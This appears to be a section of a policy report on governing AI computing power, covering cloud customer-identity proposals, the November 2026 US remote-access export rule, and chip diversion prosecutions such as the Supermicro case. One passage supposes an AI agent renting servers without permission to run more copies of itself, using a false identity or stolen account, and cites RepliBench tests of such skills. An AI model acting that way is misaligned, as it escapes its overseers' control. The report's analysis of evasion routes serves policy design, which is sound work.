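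Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 1,000 large jobs are forbidden. Software that classified 95% of each group correctly would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 of the permitted ones, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up on anything that does not match the declaration.

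### Supercomputers under supervision

During the Cold War, the United States sometimes sold a powerful computer on condition that someone supervised its use. India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In 1987 the Reagan administration approved a less powerful model than India had requested, for weather and agricultural research only, with American safeguards on access. The United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, also agreed on common safeguards for such sales. American officials could require the supplier to keep staff at the site, log the machine's use and restrict connections from remote terminals.

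A cloud company is in a stronger position than those supervisors, because it owns the machine and can switch a customer off. But the Indian machine had a few known users and one permitted purpose, so a supervisor could reasonably ask what each program did. That is harder for a cloud company, which has thousands of customers and has promised not to look at what they run.

Supervision also gave buyers a reason to build their own machines. India could not get a second Cray for a research institute in Bangalore, and in 1988 it set up a state computing centre that produced its first parallel supercomputer three years later. Safeguards could not help when a seller ignored signs of who the buyer was. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence and was fined $8.5 million.

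### The American proposal

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed an executive order on malicious cyber activity. The order targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks and moved on before investigators could identify who was responsible. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would verify the identity of their foreign customers. IaaS means rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software.

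Under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, providers would also have to report any foreigner who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure their foreign resellers verified customers too. The order set an initial reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

The Commerce Department combined the two orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule of 29 January 2024. Each provider would have written its own customer identification programme, with these minimum requirements:

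- Collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
- Verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign beneficial owners, using the 25% test or substantial control.
- Keep the records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account.
- Certify every year that the programme is up to date, and state how often the provider failed to verify a foreign customer.
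- Report large training runs by foreigners.

The duty to report would have applied before any training began. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, it would have covered any transaction that "results or could result in" training such a model, if the provider had knowledge of it in the broad sense used in the export rules. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices so that it could update the definition as AI developed. It could also have ordered providers to restrict accounts belonging to particular foreigners, or to people in a country that was a major source of attacks.

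The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already had similar requirements, which help companies spot fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. But its proposal was much broader than a check on large AI customers. It included free trials, proxy services and small virtual servers, so a web host would have had to verify the identity of a foreigner who wanted to run a blog on a small server.

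Providers did not have to verify Americans, so a foreign customer might also have avoided verification altogether just by using a plausible American name, address and payment card. The department asked commenters whether the basic details would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans. The proposal also did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule is known to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department could still finish the part on identity checks.

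According to National Law Review, the remote access rule of November 2026 is instead based on export control law, and hardware suppliers are expected to keep records of data centres' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney quote the rule's ownership test as covering "any direct or indirect ownership" by people in embargoed countries, which is stricter than a 25% threshold.

### Checking only the largest customers

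Three months before the Commerce Department made its proposal, Egan and Heim had proposed a narrower one. Checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which they suggested setting at the level of models such as GPT-4. They expected a few customers to be far above the threshold and the rest far below it. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with the provider's sales staff anyway, so a few more questions would add little work. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would push those customers towards Chinese suppliers, where the United States could no longer see what they were doing.

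Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. Besides identifying customers, providers would secure their data centres, keep usage records, check what customers declared about their work, and cut off those who broke the rules. These duties would apply to American customers too, since a domestic developer can also build a dangerous model. When the provider and the developer are close partners or the same company, as at Google, both gain from rapid progress and have little reason to report each other. Heim and colleagues recommended outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers to address this conflict of interest.

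A customer could evade a threshold by splitting its purchases, as bank customers did. If Larch trained a model for 60 days at each of three cloud companies, moving the unfinished model from one to the next, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than GPT-4's training took. Each company would see only 39% of the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total, because any of the three companies would easily notice 4,000 chips working together. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information. Cryptographic methods would let two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the others, although American competition law may limit what rivals can exchange.

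Later research has made splitting look like a bigger problem. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan warned that better methods for training across distant data centres could help developers arrange their use of computing power to avoid detection. Efficiency gains also lower the threshold a scheme would need. If algorithms have kept improving at the rate described earlier, a customer training a model to match GPT-4 at the end of 2026 would never come close to triggering Egan and Heim's first warning. Egan and Heim recommended reviewing the threshold regularly for this reason, but each reduction widens the scheme to more customers.

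### Identity rules in India and China

India already requires more than the Commerce Department proposed. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers and virtual private networks to record each customer's verified name, address and telephone number. They must also record who owns the customer, why it wants the service and which internet addresses it uses, and keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order covers Indian as well as foreign customers and sets no minimum size.

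China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, domain names and messaging. Operators must refuse service to anyone who does not identify themselves. Cloud companies ask for identification too. Alibaba Cloud, for example, requires customers to pass a real-name check to rent servers in mainland China.

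India's and China's rules show that providers can identify very large numbers of customers, but they are weaker evidence about whether identification keeps dangerous users away from AI. India's rules are mainly meant to help investigators trace cyberattacks. China's rules help censors as well as fraud investigators, and they have created a market in accounts that other people registered under their own real names.

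### How often sellers ask for identification

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports the best test of whether companies carry out such checks. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for someone to identify the real owner of such a company.

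The researchers varied the emails at random. Some seemed to come from a low-risk country, some from an official's associate in a country known for corruption, and others from someone with possible links to terrorism. In 48% of their replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Possible links to terrorism made firms less likely to reply, but some still offered an anonymous company. Mentioning the international standards made no measurable difference, and an offer to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for documents. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

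The experiment measured replies to emails rather than completed sales, and forming a company costs far less than renting 4,000 chips. A cloud company with $22 million at stake has its own reasons to find out who is paying. But a small host that rents out single servers through a website is in much the same position as the firms in the experiment. Regulators could repeat the experiment on cloud companies by sending them test customers with suspicious profiles.

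Large banks with long experience of know-your-customer (KYC) checks also fail at them. TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that its automated monitoring had not covered 92% of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion, over about six years.

### Four hard cases

A shell company can pass the first step because its registration papers are genuine. Its owner is harder to find, and may have paid someone else to appear as director and shareholder. Egan and Heim expected help from a US law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. When the owner is hidden, a cloud company has to rely on indirect signs, such as a lack of staff or an unexplained source of money. Even when a business is large,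 it can be unclear whom it serves, as American officials found with Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company.

A reseller stands between the provider and the user. Under the 2024 proposal, foreign resellers would have needed their own identification programmes, and an American provider that learned a reseller was not running one would have had 30 days to drop it. This would have given resellers a reason to have a programme on paper, but providers would still have depended on them to be honest about their customers. The Commerce Department could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat the number as confidential. However, a provider can see when a reseller's customer is using thousands of linked chips, and could refuse to continue the service until it knows who that customer is.

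Identity checks can't stop a thief who uses a stolen account, because the name, owner and payment details belong to a real and innocent customer. Only monitoring can catch the thief. Renting 4,000 H100s on someone else's account would add $240,000 a day to the bill, so the provider would probably block the order or the victim would notice. Thieves are more likely to succeed with smaller jobs. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, and calculated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

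**An AI agent** might itself try to rent computing power, perhaps to run more copies of its own model. Egan and Heim briefly raise this possibility and recommend that providers deal only with legitimate legal entities. If a company has authorised the agent to buy servers, the company is the customer and the checks apply to it. Providers would also need a way to confirm the authorisation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes digital credentials that link an agent to the person who gave it the task.

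An agent acting without permission would need a false identity, a stolen account or a human accomplice. *RepliBench* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested some of the necessary skills. The best models of early 2025 could set up rented servers but struggled to pass KYC checks. Models have become much more capable since then, so this barrier may already be weaker.

### Privacy, cost and flight

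Know-your-customer (KYC) checks create new collections of sensitive data. Egan and Heim's list of customer data includes owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers. Hackers could steal this data, and governments might misuse it. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to help the state, and to American surveillance orders covering more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report to the government of the allied country where a customer is based, which would then share some information with the US government.

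Their main answer, though, is to check only the few customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. This would exempt a dissident who rents a small server to get around censorship, but also a terrorist who rents eight chips to run a downloaded model. No threshold separates the two, because they buy the same thing. Checking every customer might deter some small buyers, but it would greatly reduce privacy, and determined buyers could still use a false identity or a stolen account.

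Cost depends on the same choice. Banking is a discouraging precedent. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that spending on financial crime compliance in the United States was $40.7 billion in 2022. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which do not sell cloud services. Designing a programme would take a manager about two weeks, and each update would take another half a week to two weeks, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time.

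Checking customers' identities is trivial for Amazon but a burden for a host with five employees. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), an industry group's response to the Commerce Department's proposal, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. The proposal would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme instead of writing their own. Applying the rule only to companies with a large number of chips would help more, because few small companies own that many.

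Some customers would leave. Several companies warned the department as early as 2021 that foreigners would move to providers outside the United States. After India's 2022 order, ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from the country, and some continued to offer Indian internet addresses from machines abroad. But someone who wants thousands of advanced AI chips has far fewer places to go than a VPN company, which needs only a few ordinary servers and can rent them almost anywhere.

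Heim and colleagues would use this scarcity to make other countries adopt the same checks. The United States and its allies could refuse chips to countries that do not supervise their cloud companies, much as access to American banks depends on following FATF standards. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this would work only while the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips, and that it could harm American chipmakers.

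## When renting computing power counts as an export

Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, legally imported 5,000 Nvidia H200s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in 2027 it rents 2,000 of them remotely to an internet company in Hangzhou. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the same puzzle of a chip that never moves. For years BIS treated such rentals as outside its rules, but since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence if the customer has access to enough chips.

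### Why renting was outside the rules

BIS first addressed the question in a January 2009 advisory opinion for a company that sold access to shared computers. It advised that the service was not subject to the export rules because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. But a provider that sent its customer a program to install was still exporting the program, and an American provider could not knowingly help anyone build a missile or a chemical weapon. In November 2014 BIS applied similar reasoning to software that runs on the provider's own servers, and concluded that a foreign customer who used it through a browser, without downloading it, had not received an export.

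The opinions became much more important in October 2022, when Chinese companies lost the right to import the best AI chips but could still rent them abroad. The Wall Street Journal described two such cases in 2025. In the first, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives, carrying data to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. In the second, an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to serve INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai.

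There is no official count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and BIS gave no figure when it announced its new rule. ByteDance's budget gives a rough idea. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned to spend about $5.5 billion that year on AI chips in China and $6.8 billion on computing power abroad, though ByteDance disputed the figures. By those figures, 55% of the planned spending was abroad. The share of computing power was probably higher, because the chips available abroad provided more computing power per dollar. If ByteDance had bought only H20s at home, at $12,000 each, and paid for H100s abroad at about $30,000 each, around three-quarters of the new computing power would have been outside China. This estimate leaves out buildings and electricity, and ByteDance was unusually keen on foreign data centres, so the estimate is a poor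 guide to China as a whole.

Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House passed the bill again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It has not become law, according to WilmerHale, and BIS acted without it.

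### How BIS connected the rental to the hardware

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act.

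BIS still does not license the rental as such. It licenses the hardware, and makes the need for a licence depend on who will use it:

1. Before shipping controlled chips or servers to a foreign data centre, the supplier must find out whether the centre gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. If it does, the supplier needs a licence, whatever country the data centre is in.
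2. The supplier must be able to show BIS information about the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
3. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the data centre that it will need permission if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit. National Law Review adds that the supplier must also tell it to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.
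4. After the chips arrive, the duty falls on whoever holds them, even if that company had no part in importing them.

The fourth step settles how the rules apply to the Johor data centre. The export rules already define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user there. Under the new rule, a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one is such a transfer, so the Johor operator "transfers" 2,000 H200s by giving the Hangzhou company access to them. The chips' combined TPP is about 31.7 million, so the operator needs a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

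A foreign-made machine with only a small share of American parts is normally exempt from US export rules under what lawyers call the de minimis provisions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that re-exporters of machines containing the chips cannot rely on those provisions if they know of a forbidden use anywhere in the supply chain.

BIS also claims that an older rule already covered many rentals. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips abroad "for an entity" based in China or another D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says these words always included a company that used more than half of a data centre's computing power from a distance. The two controls can give opposite results for the same kind of customer:

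| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Shanghai company | Share of the centre | TPP | Older control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Licence | No licence |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 158 million | No licence | Licence |
| 100,000 | 700 | 0.7% | 11.1 million | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia seems to have had the older control in mind shortly before the new rule came out. In November 2026 it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have met this condition while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times what the new limit allows.

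### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the equivalent as 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or five racks of 72 Blackwell chips. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia would have totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have totaled about 38 million if each held eight H100s.

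At 40% utilisation, the work that 758 H100s can do is:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

| | Operations | Share of GPT-4's training | Share of Grok 4's training | Rent at $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 11% | 0.5% | $4.1 million |
| One year | 9.5 × 10^24 | 45% | 1.9% | $16.6 million |

Repeating GPT-4's original training would take a little over two years on this hardware, and repeating Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. If algorithms have kept improving at the rates described earlier, training a model that matches GPT-4 at the end of 2026 would take the same chips about 16 days at the central estimate and about three months at the slow end, not counting experiments.

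Adapting a published model takes far less computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining a model with 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens, about as much text as 10,000 books, would take 1.8 × 10^20 operations. One server with eight H100s could do that in about 16 hours, for around $320.

The limit is an awkward measure of use because TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do, so a customer can make up for having fewer chips by renting them for longer. A restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit, although it can perform only about 3.4 × 10^22 operations, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it and can perform over 250 times as many. However, a limit on speed is easier to apply before a contract starts, since the supplier only has to know how many chips the customer will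 get.

The limit also does not cover the H20, which falls just below the single-chip limits. A foreign data centre could rent a Chinese company 10,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of 23.7 million, without triggering the new licence requirement. Those H20s would have as much memory bandwidth as nearly 12,000 H100s, which makes them well suited to serving a finished model.

### Linked sites and separate customers

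A provider could try to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, so BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, which share resources and workloads over a physical or digital network. If a provider gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Indonesia, neither site exceeds the limit, but together they reach 12.7 million TPP.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS has not clearly settled whether providers must add up the computing power they rent to separate restricted customers. If two unconnected Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each, each has access to about 7.9 million TPP, and together they have about 15.8 million. Combining the totals would make the rule stricter for a large cloud company with many small Chinese customers, none of which could train much.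 Counting them separately would let a company split its order among affiliates, unless someone noticed that they had the same owner.

A customer can also stay under the limit by renting from several unrelated providers, provided their networks are not linked. Renting 700 H100s from each of five companies would give it 3,500 chips. Training one model across all five would be slow and difficult, but the customer could easily run experiments or copies of a finished model at each.

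### Which customers are restricted

**A Singapore subsidiary** of a Chinese company is restricted because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS had already confirmed this for chip purchases in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. If the subsidiary rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, the supplier or the data centre would need a licence, just as if the parent had rented them.

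A customer's parent company can be hard to find. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company whose engineers flew to Malaysia had first signed its contract through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its dealers began to check end users more closely, the company registered a new business in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The November 2026 rule should catch this arrangement if someone traces the holding company to China, but a supplier that reads only the contract would see a Malaysian customer.

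A minority Chinese stake is a harder case. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30% of a company that really is run from Singapore and has no parent in China. The data centre must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control, so it should find the stake. But the licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and a 30% shareholder is not ordinarily a parent. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" more broadly, to include control as well as ownership. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, so it may question a company that moved its head office out of China just before renting chips.

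**A non-Chinese company that trains a model for a Chinese one** can also bring a data centre under the rule. BIS extends the rule to customers that train models for a D:5 company, take part in training them or provide models to such a company. A German consultancy that rents 3,000 H100s to build a model for a Shanghai carmaker is an easy case, because the computing power is plainly for the carmaker.

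Providing a model covers much more. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 5,000 rented chips for European customers and later sells access to a bank in Beijing. The bank might use only a handful of chips, and the developer may not have planned the sale during training. Counting only the chips that serve the bank would make sense, but a cautious supplier might refuse to ship until it knew more about the developer's business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to renegotiate existing contracts to get this kind of information about their customers' customers.

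**A recommendation service** is exempt, even if a Chinese company runs it. The exemption covers tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. ByteDance could rent 10,000 chips in Johor to choose which videos TikTok users see, provided the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. If it also used the chips to train a chatbot, the exemption would no longer apply. The provider might find this hard to detect, because it does not see its customers' code and both jobs can keep thousands of chips busy. The exemption also leaves Chinese companies with large stocks of advanced chips abroad that they could quickly switch to other work.

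**A private buyer with no D:5 connection** faces no limit under the November rule. Suppose a rich man in Zurich wants to build a model for a violent movement and rents 5,000 H100s from a Norwegian data centre. That is about 79 million TPP, more than six times the limit for a Chinese online shop that wants a chatbot. The data centre checks whether anyone in a D:5 country owns or controls his company, finds that nobody does, and can truthfully tell its chip supplier so. Older controls would apply if he were on a sanctions list, or if the seller learned that he wanted help with a biological weapon. The November rule gives no one a reason to ask what he plans to do, although the same customer checks could cover purpose as well as nationality.

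National Law Review points out that the rule covers only foreign data centres, because chips that stay in the United States have not left the country. The rule's text therefore doesn't stop the Hangzhou company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia. American officials could investigate or cut off a customer renting there more easily than one renting in Johor, but the Commerce Department has not completed the rule that would make American providers verify their foreign customers.

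### The five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Besides looking at customers, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. It considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. According to National Law Review, the first four had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

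Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without one of these licences, while a Malaysian company building next door needs one even if it will serve only Malaysian hospitals. The exemption doesn't cover the control on remote access, so Microsoft would need a licence to give a Chinese company remote access to more than 12 million TPP in Johor.

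The United Arab Emirates has its own terms, which exempt certain approved companies instead of American-owned ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 1.9 billion. Because the remote access control applies worldwide, G42 would need another licence to rent even 1% of them to Chinese companies.

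Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, not merely have applied. The schedule is tight because the executive order on export licensing gives agencies up to 90 days to resolve an application. Even an operator that applied on the first day might have to choose between cutting off its customer and risking its future supply of chips. BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of computing power that triggers this duty, although the term probably refers to the 12 million TPP limit.

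### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS has the strongest case for restricting rentals when a supplier is about to ship the chips. It has long controlled goods based on how the recipient will use them, and renting out chips to a restricted company is one such use.

The case is weaker for chips that are already installed, because BIS has to treat the start of a rental as a transfer even though the operator keeps the chips. The established definition of a transfer does include a change of use without a change of owner, but BIS had advised for years that providing computing power was not subject to its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, as WilmerHale notes. An agency can ask Congress to confirm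 a power it already has, but BIS's earlier advice makes that explanation harder to accept here.

The most doubtful part of BIS's position is its claim that the 2023 control always covered a restricted company that used most of a data centre. If it did, some operators were breaking the law while following what they took to be BIS's advice, and BIS now tells them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban nobody had noticed was there all along. BIS can reply that the 2009 opinion concerned the rental service, whereas the 2023 rule concerned the shipment of chips. But if "for an entity" clearly included remote users, it is odd that BIS waited three years to say so.

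A court may not settle this soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules, so a company would probably have to raise the point when BIS tried to punish it, or argue that BIS had plainly exceeded the statute. Few companies will want to risk a penalty to get a ruling. Most data centre operators also need new chips every few years, which gives them a reason to obey BIS even if they think it is wrong.

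The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about future rentals, but it would not by itself show that BIS was right about earlier rentals.

### What host countries have done

BIS depends on the countries where the data centres are. Since July 2025, before the November rule, Malaysia has required a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The requirement helps stop chips from leaving Malaysia for China, but it has no effect on a Chinese customer who uses chips that stay in Johor.

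The week before BIS issued its rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could reveal missing chips. A site with 10,000 H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers should draw about 13 megawatts when busy, so if it never drew more than two megawatts, its operator would need to explain where the chips were. To learn who was renting the chips, Malaysia would also need the customer records that BIS now expects suppliers to obtain.

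Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that the country had no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use deception to get round them. A Singaporean data-centre operator that openly rents chips to a Chinese company deceives nobody, so under this approach Singapore would have little reason to intervene, even if the operator had no American licence.

BIS has given host governments reasons to go further. When it reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it will consider how well that country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with American enforcement. It also says that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. Malaysia and Singapore earn money from data centres with both American and Chinese customers. Stricter checks could cost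 them some of the Chinese business, but losing access to Nvidia's chips would cost them much of their remaining data-centre income.

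## How controlled chips are diverted, and how many

If the data centre in Johor shipped its 2,000 H200s to Hangzhou instead of renting them out, that would be diversion, because the chips themselves would go to a place the licence rules forbid. Chinese companies have also obtained computing power from American chips without diversion, by buying chips just below the export limits in force at the time, such as the H800 and the H20, and by renting stronger ones abroad.

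Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. A company can own both kinds, and a finished model does not show which chips were used to train it.

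### The usual pattern

American prosecutors describe a similar arrangement in most of their cases. A customer in China wants chips that can't be exported there without a licence. An intermediary orders them, often from a third country, and signs papers naming itself or another local company as the end user. Once the chips arrive, the intermediary sends them on to the customer.

Diverting chips through intermediaries was easier before November 2026, because the first shipment often needed no licence. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* noted in March 2026 that exporters could ship Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without one. No official reviewed these sales in advance, and the seller had little more than the buyer's word that the chips would stay in the country. BIS now requires licences for all three countries, so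 most intermediaries there have to deceive BIS as well as the seller.

Sometimes the seller knows about the diversion, or some people within it do. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that a server maker's co-founder helped to deceive his own company.

### The Supermicro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to break the export rules, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

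The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the company claimed to be the end user but had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants also allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse for inspectors to find.

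The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors have not said publicly how much of it reached China or how many chips were involved. At $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy between 40,000 and 67,000 chips, and $510 million between 8,000 and 14,000.

The rush in the spring of 2025 came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for Southeast Asia. According to Business Standard, prosecutors quote a January 2025 message in which Liaw told a Company-1 executive to speed up the orders before 13 May. BIS never enforced the rule, but if the prosecutors are right, it still changed the timing of the shipments.

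Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to begin on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw or Chang, and in mid-November Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court.

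Supermicro itself is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. In August 2026, Taiwan separately indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal server exports to China, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

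### Smaller shipments and a failed order

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, over much smaller shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four planned exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

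The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China and bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. All four defendants face charges of export violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No plea or verdict is known.

Another set of charges concerns chips that never left the seller. In October 2023 a man who claimed to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, from a Californian firm for about $170 million, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). He certified that the servers were not meant for China and paid more than $20 million towards them. The chip manufacturer could not confirm that there was a real user in Thailand, and the order fell through, as did a second one for 500 servers. The US Department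 of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced charges against three men in March 2026. A customer check by private companies seems to have stopped the shipment, even though the sale to Thailand looked legal on paper.

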